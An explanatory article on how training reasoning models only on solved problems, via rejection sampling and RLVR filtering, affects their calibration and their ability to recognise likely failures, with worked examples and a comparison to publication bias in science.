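# What training only on solved problems does to a model's calibration and its knowledge of its own failures

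## What do calibration and success-only training data mean?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, sometimes thousands of words, before it gives a final answer. Developers train these models largely on problems whose answers a program can check. At several points in the process, they discard the failed attempts, and with them the problems that no attempt solved. The remaining data is success-only data. Developers discard failures because a model that imitates wrong solutions will produce wrong solutions. But failures also carry information about how hard a problem was and how often a plausible answer turns out to be wrong, so a model trained without them might become overconfident.

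A lack of failures in the training data is not the only possible cause of overconfidence. The reward could also cause it, if training rewards right answers but gives no reward for either a wrong answer or an honest "I don't know". Or the model may have a decent internal estimate of its chances that its answers don't reflect. These explanations call for different fixes (changing the data, changing the reward, or getting the model to use the estimate it already has), and an experiment that supports one often provides little evidence about the others.

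### From raw text to a reasoning model

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in web-scale text. Nobody filters this text to keep only successful solutions. OpenAI's *GPT-4* announcement lists "correct and incorrect solutions to math problems, weak and strong reasoning" among the contents of the training data. This stage produces a base model, which continues text and has no particular habit of answering questions.

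The next stage is imitation, called supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects prompts with good responses and trains the model to predict those responses token by token, with the same loss as in pretraining. For a reasoning model, the responses include reasoning traces, the written steps leading to the answer. Many of these traces now come from other models, and developers filter them heavily.

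The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as sampling several answers to each of many questions, adjusting the model towards the correct ones, and repeating this on the same questions. An automatic checker supplies the reward, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The checker extracts the final answer and compares it with the known one in mathematics, and runs the code against tests in programming. Imitation typically goes over its data once or twice, whereas RLVR can revisit the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times. Most commercial models also go through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the reward comes from a second model trained on people's preferences between answers.

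In practice, developers run these stages more than once. According to Lambert, the best-documented recipe is the one for DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model released in January 2025. DeepSeek first fine-tuned a base model on more than 100,000 heavily filtered traces from an earlier reinforcement-learning run. It then ran RLVR until the gains levelled off, used the resulting model to generate about 800,000 new fine-tuning examples (roughly three quarters reasoning problems), and finished with a round of training on both checkable problems and human preferences. Newer recipes add a stage that merges several specialist models into one, but the specialists still go through imitation and then reinforcement learning.

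### How rejection sampling removes failures

DeepSeek built those 800,000 examples by rejection sampling, and the fine-tuning that follows is the purest case of success-only training. An attempt here means one complete try by a model at a problem (papers also say "rollout" or "trajectory"). With a checker as the filter, the procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a set of problems with checkable answers.
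2. Have the current model make many attempts at each. Lambert gives 10 to 30 or more as typical, at a temperature of 0.7 to 1.0. (Temperature is a setting that controls how far sampling strays from the model's likeliest next token.)
3. Run the checker on every attempt and keep those it accepts.
4. Fine-tune the model to imitate the kept attempts.

The third step removes failed attempts at solved problems and every problem on which all the attempts failed. The fine-tuning data then contain no record of those unsolved problems. Unless someone records the success counts, the data also don't show whether a trace came from a problem the model solved once in thirty tries or on all thirty.

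How much disappears from the training data depends on the selection rule. Lambert describes the older form of the method, in which a learned reward model scores attempts on a continuous scale and the developer keeps the best. If the developer keeps the best attempt at each problem, every problem stays in the data, even where the best attempt is poor. Keeping the best attempts overall can drop some problems entirely. In Lambert's example, which has five problems and four attempts at each, the top five attempts overall include two at the third problem and none at the fifth.

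### What RLVR does with a failed attempt

RLVR treats failures differently. The most widely discussed algorithm for it, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), scores each attempt against the other attempts at the same problem. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, write the score, called the advantage, as

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

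In a group of eight attempts with two successes, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each success gets a weight of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. Training raises the probability of the two successful attempts and lowers that of the six failed ones, with a total weight of about 3.46 in each direction (2 × 1.73 and 6 × 0.58).

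Failed attempts do shape the model under GRPO, so it is wrong to call RLVR success-only without qualification. But their effect is narrow. Every token in an attempt receives the same advantage, so training on a failed attempt discourages the correct steps before a fatal error as much as the error itself. Making a particular failed attempt less likely also doesn't teach the model to say when it will probably fail.

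The model learns from a failed attempt only if another attempt at the same problem succeeds. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The same happens when all eight succeed. DAPO, a variant of GRPO that Lambert describes, filters out both kinds of group for this reason. With one success in eight, the successful attempt gets an advantage of about +2.65, more than either success got in the group with two. Some researchers think it is a bias to give extra weight to groups where nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail, so they drop the division by the standard deviation. Lambert points out that this has a drawback, because problems the model rarely solves may be among the most useful for training.

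### Scoring confidence

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. The usual single-number summary is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, an evaluator sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by its bin's share of the answers.

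| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 60% | 40 | 22 | 55% | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The ECE is 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.14. The model's overconfidence, which is its average confidence minus its overall accuracy, is also 14 points (78% − 64%). The two measures agree only because the model is overconfident in both bins. A model that was overconfident in one bin and underconfident in the other could have a large ECE and no overconfidence on average.

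A model can be well calibrated and still lack discrimination, the ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If it attaches 70% confidence to every answer and gets 70% of them right, its ECE is zero, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. Researchers usually measure discrimination with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The model that always gives 70% scores 0.5, which is chance. The model in the table scores slightly better, about 0.58, despite its worse calibration. A model can also be badly overconfident and still have a perfect AUROC of 1, for example if it gives 99% to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one.

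The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. The model in the table scores 0.25, the same as it would by saying 50% every time. Saying 70% every time would score 0.21.

A drop in ECE during training doesn't by itself show that a model has become better at judging its own answers, because ECE can also fall when accuracy rises. A model that always states 95% confidence has an ECE of 0.35 when it is right 60% of the time and 0.05 when it is right 90% of the time, even if it has learned nothing about its own errors. Ma and colleagues warn of this effect in reinforcement learning.

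### Where the confidence number comes from

All these scores need a confidence figure, which researchers get in three ways that can give different results. One is to read it from token probabilities. This works well for multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter and the confidence is that letter's probability. It works less well for free text. The probability of a complete answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks with length (a thousand tokens at 99% each give about 0.00004). Probability is also split among paraphrases such as "Paris" and "It's Paris".

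A simpler method is to prompt the model to state its confidence as a percentage along with its answer. The percentage is easy to read and takes almost no extra compute, but it is also generated text, and training can shape it separately from the answer.

The remaining method relies on agreement among samples. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, drew 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean "Paris", confidence in Paris is 70%. This method requires generating 50 answers to each question instead of one.

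A model's confidence can be measured before or after it answers. In-advance confidence is its estimate, made before it starts, that it will succeed, and after-the-fact confidence is its estimate that an answer it has already produced is right. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) measured both in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. For after-the-fact confidence, they showed a model one of its own answers, asked whether it was true or false, and recorded the probability it gave to "true". For in-advance confidence, they added a small output layer and trained it to predict "I know" or "I don't know" from the question alone. The training labels came from 30 sampled answers per question, so a question with 20 right answers and 10 wrong ones was included 20 times as "I know" and 10 times as "I don't know". The layer was therefore trained to predict the pass rate, which is the probability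 that this model solves this problem in one attempt. If the wrong answers had been filtered out, every label would have been "I know".

### Early findings, and what has happened to them

The idea that post-training damages calibration goes back to work from 2022 and 2023 on models that are now long outdated. Kadavath and colleagues tested Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. The probabilities the largest base models gave to the lettered options matched their accuracy well, and calibration improved with size. The result depended on the format. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both got worse, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. Confidence estimates made before answering were good on familiar types of question but uneven on others. A predictor trained only on trivia reached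 an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions but 0.62 on grade-school mathematics.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-4's calibration before and after post-training, a comparison people still cite. On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the pretrained model was highly calibrated, and the post-trained model was markedly less so. *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern in three fine-tuned open models related to Meta's LLaMA, which were more accurate but less calibrated than their base models.

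Some of the miscalibration may have been easy to correct. Kadavath and colleagues found that their RLHF-trained models looked badly miscalibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 spread the probabilities out again and largely fixed the problem on three evaluations. A single temperature adjustment can only work if the models' more confident answers are still more likely to be right. They cautioned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do harm that temperature could not undo. RLVR is much more intensive, and Ma and colleagues report that overconfidence grows under it.

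Nakkiran and colleagues have since strengthened the evidence for this pattern with more than 650 evaluations across four model families, and they offer an explanation. The loss used in pretraining penalises miscalibration. If a model puts 70% on answers that are right 60% of the time, moving some probability away from them lowers the loss, and this change is simple enough that training should make it. Rewarding correct answers does not penalise miscalibration in this way. The explanation applies only if the model can predict the spread of its own answers before it starts writing. On hard mathematics it can't, because the answer depends on reasoning it has yet to do. The results fit this explanation. Base models were well calibrated when they answered directly and poorly calibrated on mathematics when they reasoned first. In the second case they were underconfident, because the most common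 answer was nearly always right but made up only a weak plurality of the model's answers.

Their closest look at training methods compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base version and a version fine-tuned by imitation were better calibrated than a third, which was trained further with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Rejection sampling also trains by imitation, so on this theory it should produce a model calibrated to the data it imitates, which contain no failures. The Mistral comparison varied the training objective but not the filter, so it cannot show how filtering out failures affects calibration.

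The GPT-4 result covers only one model on one kind of question, and post-training does not always hurt. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) compared base and post-trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 and found that the post-trained ones had lower ECE and higher AUROC at every size and with all three methods of estimating confidence. "Post-training" covers many recipes, and its effect evidently depends on the recipe and on how confidence is measured.

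### Three abilities that filtering might distort

Calibration research mostly concerns confidence in answers, but a model that reasons at length also has to judge a problem's difficulty before it starts, which means estimating its own pass rate. Some problems have solutions that the model will rarely or never find, and if it can't identify these problems, it will use its whole reasoning budget on them. Once it has an answer, it has to estimate its uncertainty about that answer, and ECE, AUROC and the Brier score apply directly to this second estimate.

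While working on a problem, a model also has to recognise dead ends, which are points in its reasoning from which it cannot reach the goal without going back. There is no standard score for this, partly because the final answer shows only whether the model got out of a dead end, not when it noticed it. Success-only traces may well contain dead ends, but only ones that the solver escaped.

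## What information is lost when only solved attempts are kept?

Developers remove failures from training data in three ways: they drop failed attempts, drop problems that no attempt solved, and cut failed branches out of solutions that reached the right answer. These are easy to confuse because one pipeline may do all three as data cleaning. Dropping failed attempts hides how often a reasonable attempt fails. Dropping unsolved problems leaves no examples of tasks the model can't solve. Cutting failed branches removes the dead ends that occur even in successful attempts.

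### Dropping failed attempts

In *Marathoner*, Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to work on programming tasks for hours at a time. They built 53,000 tasks from changes programmers had made to public code repositories, 3,000 of them by chaining five smaller tasks together. A stronger model, Kimi K3, then attempted the tasks in three harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and runs its commands. Kimi K3 passed all of a task's tests 14,159 times in Claude Code, 13,583 times in Codex and 13,078 times in OpenClaw, and the small model learned to imitate those 40,820 successes.

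Zhang and colleagues don't report how many attempts Kimi K3 made at each task. If it made one per task in each harness, it made 159,000 attempts and failed about three quarters of them, but the training set would look the same if the failure rate had been much higher or lower. The 40,820 traces cover at most 40,820 tasks, so at least 12,180 tasks (23%) are missing from the training set, and more are missing if the model solved some tasks in several harnesses.

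Zhang and colleagues give two reasons for keeping only solved attempts. The small model then imitates correct work, and the tasks themselves are checked, because a task that Kimi K3 solved cannot be badly broken. This check matters for synthetic tasks, whose tests may not match their instructions.

Some pipelines also remove signs of doubt from the successful attempts. Tencent's *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a vision-language model for robots. To make its reasoning data, Tencent had an intermediate version of the model attempt each question four times. It kept attempts with correct answers, used a second model to reject weak reasoning, and favoured questions on which the attempts agreed, which left about a million traces. Agreement among samples is a standard measure of confidence, so favouring it removes questions on which the model was unsure, even if it sometimes answered them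 correctly. However, Tencent's fine-tuning data also include failed robot tasks, with questions about what went wrong and how to recover.

Failed attempts show how a model goes wrong as well as how often. In *Beyond Rejection Sampling*, Deng, Tong and colleagues (2026) sampled a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on a large problem set to study what the filter removes. The model nearly always solved about 40% of the problems and nearly always failed about 18%. Its wrong answers were usually more varied on harder problems (the correlation between error rate and variety was 0.55). But on some problems it failed often and gave almost the same wrong answer every time, which looks like a settled misconception. Rejection sampling deletes both kinds of failure, although a developer who wanted to teach a model about its own errors would treat them differently, because disagreement among samples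 is a good warning of varied errors but a poor warning of repeated ones.

### Dropping problems that no attempt solved

Figures in *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) show how many problems disappear when a developer keeps only successful attempts. The team gathered 27,661 software issues from four public datasets, and two teacher models attempted each issue between 3 and 12 times. The teachers solved 14,923 issues at least once and never solved the other 12,738 (46%). The unsolved share ranged from 29% to 56% across the datasets.

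Song and colleagues then kept only the issues that the teachers had solved on some attempts and failed on others. They reused the same distribution of issues for reinforcement learning. The model therefore did not train at either stage on any issue that its teachers had never solved.

Other developers screen out unsolved problems before training starts. *Magistral* (2025) reports how many problems Mistral kept for its first reasoning model. Mistral began with 699,000 mathematics problems and removed those whose answers a program couldn't check, which left 501,000. An existing Mistral model then made 16 attempts at each problem, and Mistral discarded the problems the model never solved or solved too easily. Mistral trained a stronger model on the remaining problems, used it to regrade the entire original collection, and again removed the easiest problems and the unsolved ones, which left 38,000.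 The second round of grading was meant to recover hard problems, many of which the weaker model would have marked as unsolvable. The published total doesn't show how many of the discarded problems were too easy and how many were too hard.

Developers have a good reason to distrust unsolved problems. *Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling* (2026) describes a training set that excludes problems strong models never solved, "as they may be impossible to solve". A problem may have a wrong reference answer or lack a premise, and training on it would then teach the model something false. It may also be a beyond-capability problem, which has a solution that this model rarely or never finds. Both kinds produce the same record, sixteen failures in sixteen attempts, so the filter removes both. The loss may be small for teaching a model to solve problems, since a problem without a correct solution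 offers nothing to imitate, but the filter also removes the most useful examples in the collection for teaching the model to recognise problems it can't solve.

*Magistral* also describes removing problems on which most attempts gave the same answer and that answer disagreed with the reference. When a strong model is this consistent, the reference is often wrong. But the filter also removes problems on which the model repeats the same mistake, as Deng and colleagues found. Without checking the answers independently, a developer can't know how many of the removed problems were mislabelled and on how many the model was confidently wrong.

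### Cutting failed branches out of successful solutions

A successful attempt can include several wrong turns, and deleting them makes the trace shorter and reduces the compute needed to train on it. *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026) reproduces a prompt from a production system that did this for research agents, which answer questions by searching and reading over many rounds. The prompt instructs a language model to find rounds it can delete without changing the correctness of the final answer. These include searches that returned nothing, directions the agent tried and abandoned, and repeated checks of an established fact. The prompt keeps a failed search if it caused a change of strategy in a later round, which preserves some of the connection between a setback and the response to it. It makes no such exception for abandoned directions.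 The edited trace goes straight from the step before the wrong turn to the step after it, so the agent appears to have known which direction to take.

A less drastic method leaves the failed step in the trace but doesn't train the model to produce it. *Iris* (2026) describes doing this for a search agent, on trajectories that reached the right answer but contain a poor turn, such as a redundant search or a call to a tool that doesn't exist. The training loss skips the poor turn, but later turns still have it in their context. *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) uses a similar method for an agent that operates phone and computer screens. Xiaomi first discards every unsuccessful episode, then finds steps in which the agent repeated itself while stuck, and removes them from the training labels but keeps them in the history.

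Deleting a dead end loses more information than masking it. If a step is masked, the model still learns from what came next, so it can learn to turn back after a repeated action that achieved nothing. Deletion removes both the mistake and the point at which it was noticed. Keeping failed branches also has a drawback, because a model that imitates everything in a trace learns the errors along with the corrections. Xiaomi masks repeated steps on the grounds that imitating them would teach an agent to keep repeating itself when stuck.

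Developers can also filter by the amount of backtracking. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) reports retraining a 7-billion-parameter model after removing the reasoning traces that branched most often, to improve fine-tuning. Even if all the remaining traces are intact, the collection contains fewer changes of direction than the teacher made.

These practices are common but not universal. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a pipeline that selects trajectories by how the agent worked, whether or not it finished the task. A reviewing model keeps an unfinished attempt if the agent responded to evidence and made progress, even if it never overcame the final obstacle. It rejects attempts in which the agent ignored feedback or repeated actions that had no effect. The data therefore includes some unsolved tasks,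 but only failures that the reviewer found instructive, so the proportion of failures in the data is still a poor measure of how often the teacher fails.

### A worked example with 1,000 problems

Suppose a developer has 1,000 problems. On each attempt, the model has a 0.9 probability of solving each of 400 problems, 0.5 for each of another 300, and 0.1 for each of the remaining 300. The model makes four attempts at each problem, and the developer keeps every success. On average, the results are as follows.

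| Pass rate | Problems | Attempts | Kept traces | Share of kept traces | Problems with no kept trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 400 | 1,600 | 1,440 | 66.7% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 300 | 1,200 | 600 | 27.8% | 19 |
| 0.1 | 300 | 1,200 | 120 | 5.6% | 197 |
| All | 1,000 | 4,000 | 2,160 | 100% | 216 |

Hard problems make up 30% of the collection but 5.6% of the training traces. About two thirds of them have no trace in the training data, because all four attempts at a problem with a pass rate of 0.1 fail with probability 0.9⁴ ≈ 66%. The mean pass rate is 0.54 across the whole collection but 0.74 across the kept traces, when each trace is assigned the pass rate of its problem.

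That gap follows from a general rule. Each problem enters the kept set in proportion to its pass rate, so the average pass rate behind a kept trace is

mean of (pass rate)² / mean pass rate = mean + variance / mean

Here the variance is 0.110, and 0.54 + 0.110/0.54 ≈ 0.74. The gap is zero if every problem is equally hard and grows as the problems vary more in difficulty. It doesn't depend on the number of attempts. With 30 attempts at each problem instead of four, only about 13 of the hard problems would drop out of the data, but hard problems would still supply 5.6% of the traces.

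Keeping one trace per solved problem corrects some of this imbalance. In the example, the share of traces from hard problems rises to 13%, and the average pass rate of the problems behind the traces falls to 0.65. If the model makes 30 attempts at each problem and one success is kept, the hard share reaches 29%, close to the original 30%. But with one trace each, all solved problems look equally easy.

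*DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern in a real dataset, MetaMathQA. Other researchers had made its synthetic solutions by rejection sampling from the training problems of MATH, a competition mathematics benchmark. The hardest of MATH's five levels had the most training problems but accounted for only 10.5% of the synthetic solutions, and rejection sampling produced no correct solution for 51.1% of its problems. The models involved are old, but keeping only correct solutions underrepresents hard problems for any model whose problems vary in difficulty.

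Tong and colleagues wanted more hard problems in the data because they expected a model to learn more from them. One of their methods keeps sampling until every problem has 40 correct solutions or reaches a limit on attempts. Another collects more solutions for harder problems. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) similarly gives each problem two attempts, then ten more to the problems still unsolved, then a hundred to those that remain. These methods restore coverage of hard problems, but the number of traces no longer reflects the pass rate. For example, a problem with one success in two attempts can end up with fewer traces than one with three successes in a hundred.

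### Why the pass rate cannot be recovered

The example shows which problems lose out. A separate argument shows that, even for problems that survive, the kept traces don't reveal how often the model failed. For any successful trace,

probability among kept traces = probability that the model writes it / pass rate

and for a failed trace the probability among kept traces is zero. Dividing by the pass rate makes the probabilities of the successful traces add up to one, and it also removes the pass rate from the result.

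Suppose a model can solve two equations by either factoring or graphing. On the first, 54% of its attempts succeed by factoring and 36% by graphing, so its pass rate is 90%. On the second, 6% succeed by factoring and 4% by graphing, so its pass rate is 10%. For both equations, 60% of the kept traces use factoring and 40% use graphing. A model that imitates these traces perfectly will learn that split, but not that the pass rates differed.

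The pass rate of a solved problem cannot be estimated from the kept traces alone, because any pass rate above zero could have produced the same distribution of traces, given a suitable number of attempts. Statisticians call such a quantity unidentified, and collecting more solved traces would not help. Science has a similar problem when journals publish only statistically significant results.

The same thing happens if the developer attaches an explicit confidence estimate to each trace. Suppose the model has to state a probability of success c, and training penalises it by the usual log loss, which is −ln c after a success and −ln(1 − c) after a failure. On unfiltered attempts at a problem with pass rate p, the average loss is lowest when c equals p. On success-only data the second penalty never applies, so the loss falls to zero when c is 1, whatever the problem's pass rate.

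Rejection sampling still preserves some information about the pass rate in the number of successful traces kept for each problem. If the model attempted every problem 30 times, a problem with 27 traces was probably easy and one with three was probably hard. Someone who knew the number of attempts could estimate the pass rates quite well. Capping the number of traces per problem removes this signal, as does sampling until every problem has the same number. Deduplication weakens it too, since 27 near-copies of one solution may be reduced to a single trace.

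Even if every correct trace is kept, the model may learn little from the number of traces per problem. Patel (2025) explains in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* that developers can compute the fine-tuning loss from the first token of the answer onwards, in which case the model is never trained to predict the problem itself. The model then gets more practice on a problem with 27 traces than on one with three, but the loss doesn't train it to predict how many traces there were. When the traces come from a teacher, the counts measure the teacher's pass rate, and Kimi K3's pass rate would be a poor guide to what a 9-billion-parameter student can do.

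A student that matched the kept traces exactly would solve every training problem on every attempt, so the belief "I always succeed" would be true for those problems. It becomes false on new problems, where the student's own attempts go wrong. Whether success-only training makes a model overconfident therefore depends on how the model generalises, and we can't infer that from the identification argument.

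### What the kept traces still reveal

Success-only traces range from a few hundred words to many thousands, and harder problems tend to have longer traces. *U-Space* (2026) found that, on four benchmarks with three models pooled, the median incorrect trace was between 1.33 and 4.79 times as long as the median correct one, although the two distributions overlapped a great deal. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that output length alone separated right answers from wrong ones on a mathematics benchmark with an AUROC between 0.838 and 0.929 in eight models. The signal was about as strong in models without reasoning training as in models with it, so it isn't a by-product of that training. However, it transferred badly between benchmarks, with its AUROC falling by between 0.079 and 0.220 when it was fitted on one and applied to another.

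Both studies needed wrong answers to find the relationship between trace length and failure. In a success-only dataset, every trace succeeds, whatever its length. A model could still learn from such data that some kinds of problem take longer, which might help it rank problems by difficulty. But to infer from a long attempt that it will probably fail, the model needs evidence about failures from somewhere else. Some pipelines also remove some of the information about length. Song and colleagues removed successful runs of more than 100 turns or 80,000 tokens, about 5% of the total, because they risked running out of memory. In their data the success rate fell steadily as runs grew longer, so the runs they cut were from the range of lengths where failure was most common.

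Self-corrections in a trace, such as "wait, that's wrong", may mark out hard problems, but they seem to add little to what trace length already shows about whether the answer is right. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) analyzes trace wording on two tasks, with length held constant. The density of self-corrections had no significant relationship with correctness on either task. Hedging phrases were more frequent in wrong attempts on one task but not on the other.

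The model also has knowledge from pretraining, whose data weren't filtered to remove wrong solutions. Success-only data can't teach it to distinguish a problem it solves 90% of the time from one it solves 10% of the time. This doesn't prove that the model must forget what it already knew, because the data don't directly train it to stop making the distinction. Fine-tuning might overwrite that knowledge if every trace has the same assured tone, or leave it in place but unused.

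Training only on successes does not always teach a model to assume that its work is finished. SWE-Master's agent was fine-tuned only on successful runs before it entered reinforcement learning, where at first about 20% of its attempts ran out of time or space before it submitted anything. It kept writing and revising tests. When Song and colleagues checked the unfinished work, 24.3% of these attempts had already solved the issue. They blame underconfidence and tests that the agent had made too strict, but they didn't measure the agent's confidence, so underconfidence is an interpretation.

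### Where reinforcement learning loses its failures

RLVR is partly success-only, but failed attempts still change the model when they share a group with a success. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that, for right-or-wrong rewards, a GRPO update points from the failed attempts towards the successful ones and is multiplied by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. That multiplier is 0.5 when four of eight attempts succeed, 0.33 when one does and zero when none does.

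For a problem with pass rate p and a group of G attempts, the chance that every attempt fails is (1 − p)^G. In the example with 1,000 problems and groups of eight, each hard problem has a 43% chance of an all-failed group, so about 129 of the 300 hard problems would give no signal on a given pass. This loss is milder than in rejection sampling because the model will usually try the same problems again. A problem with a pass rate of 0.1 is very unlikely to have all-failed groups on ten passes in a row. But at a pass rate of 0.001, more than 99% of groups fail entirely, and the problem may contribute nothing during an entire training run.

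How common this is depends on the problems and the model. Bay and Yearick used published results for 215,608 mathematics problems, each of which an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had attempted 64 times. The model never solved 4.0% of them and always solved 7.2%. They calculated that with groups of eight attempts, 44% of the problems would give no signal because the attempts would either all fail or all succeed. With groups of 64, the figure would be 17%. These figures describe one fixed model. A problem with no success in 64 attempts may still be solvable for the model, since even with a pass rate of 4% or 5%, all 64 could fail by chance.

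Even on problems the model sometimes solves, most failures can go unused. If the pass rate is 1% and each group has eight attempts, a failed attempt has only about a 7% chance of sharing its group with a success. The other 93% of failures leave the model unchanged, even though they are the clearest evidence that the problem is too hard for it.

*DAPO* (2025) uses dynamic sampling, which discards groups whose attempts all succeed or all fail and samples more problems until the batch contains only mixed groups. The model would have learned nothing from the discarded groups, but their problems lose their places in the batch to others. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticises dynamic sampling for concentrating training on a narrow band of medium difficulty. It instead gives hard problems more attempts, which raises the chance of getting a success to compare with the failures.

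Under dynamic sampling, problems on which every attempt fails have no influence on what the model writes, but the failures that remain in a batch can influence it strongly. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) proves that, on problems with a pass rate below one half, dynamic sampling increases the average push away from a wrong answer by more than it increases the average push towards a right one. This happens because failures in all-failed groups, which had no effect, no longer dilute the average. The paper treats this as a defect because training goes towards avoiding particular wrong answers when it could be strengthening rare correct ones.

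*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) drops problems with a success rate of 0% or 100% after each pass through the data, then readmits the hard ones with a probability of 10%, in case the model has become able to solve them. If the model fails every attempt again, it still learns nothing from those failures.

Failures become scarcer as training improves the model. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, gave a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model 128 attempts at each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH. It made no mistakes on 2,455 of them and between one and seven on another 2,147. If the model fails a problem once in 128 tries, all 16 attempts in a typical group would be correct about 88% of the time, so ordinary sampling rarely turns up the errors it still makes on such problems.

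## What does research on publication bias show about learning from successes?

The scientific literature resembles a training set of solved problems, because many studies that find no effect are never published. This makes hypotheses look more successful than they are. Psychologists and medical researchers have measured this bias for decades, and the best measurements compare published papers with a complete list of the studies that researchers ran. Chemists have also trained predictive models with and without failed experiments, which is closer to the question about reasoning models.

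### How much of science ends up in the file drawer

The psychologist Robert Rosenthal named the problem in *The file drawer problem and tolerance for null results* (1979). In the worst case, he wrote, journals would contain the 5% of studies that reach statistical significance by chance, and the other 95% would sit in file drawers. Rosenthal couldn't count the hidden studies, so he calculated how many it would take to make a published finding non-significant. In one example, 94 experiments had tested whether people's expectations of others become self-fulfilling. It would have taken 3,263 hidden studies with an average effect of zero to make their combined result non-significant, and Rosenthal thought it unlikely that so many existed. But far fewer would be enough if researchers also hid results that pointed the other way, because the hidden studies would then average below zero.

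To count unpublished studies, a researcher needs a list made before anyone knew the results. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication bias in the social sciences*, used the records of a US programme that runs survey experiments for academics with money from the National Science Foundation. Every experiment had passed peer review as a proposal, so the null results didn't come only from badly conceived studies. Journals published 56 of the 91 experiments with strong results, but only 10 of the 48 with null results. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, points out that researchers never wrote up about two thirds of the null results. Journals published 10 of the roughly 17 that were written up, which is close to the rate for strong results. Most of the unpublished null results were therefore missing because researchers hadn't written them up, so no editor ever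 saw them.

A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must send its trial results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whatever they show, so the FDA's files include trials that journals never published. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared those files with the journal articles for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants. The FDA had judged 38 trials positive, and 37 of them were published. It had judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were never published, 3 were published as negative, and 11 were published in a form that made them look positive. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, while the FDA had judged only 51% of all the trials positive. The published effects were also 32% larger on average than those in the FDA's files.

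In a registered report, the journal reviews the plan for a study and agrees to publish it before the results exist, so it can't select studies by their results. *An excess of positive results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with 152 standard papers in psychology. The data supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the standard papers. Publication bias probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since researchers choose the format and may choose it for riskier hypotheses or for replications of doubtful findings. But it is hard to believe that 96% of the hypotheses psychologists test are right.

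Machine learning research has the same problem. Lee cites a review by McGreivy and Hakim (2024) of 82 articles that used machine learning to solve equations from fluid dynamics. In 93% of them, the researchers claimed to beat standard numerical methods, and 79% of those claims rested on comparisons with weak baselines.

### What happens to the results that survive

A filter that keeps only significant results hides most studies of a weak effect, and it also distorts the ones it keeps. Suppose a treatment raises people's scores by 0.2 standard deviations, and a study with 50 people in each group estimates this effect with a standard error of 0.2. If many teams ran the study, about two thirds of their estimates would fall between 0 and 0.4. By the usual rule, an estimate is significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, so a positive estimate has to reach 0.39. About 17% of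 the studies would get there, and their average estimate would be

0.2 + 0.2 × 1.49 ≈ 0.50

Here 1.49 is the average of a standard normal variable when it exceeds 0.96, the number of standard errors between the true effect and the 0.39 threshold. On average, the significant studies exaggerate the effect by a factor of 2.5. None of them can report the true value, because 0.2 is below the threshold. The unpublished, non-significant studies average about 0.14. Only someone with access to both groups could recover the true effect.

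The exaggeration shrinks quickly as studies get larger:

| People per group | Standard error | Smallest significant benefit | Studies that find one | Their average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 17% | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 52% | 0.28 |
| 800 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 98% | 0.20 |

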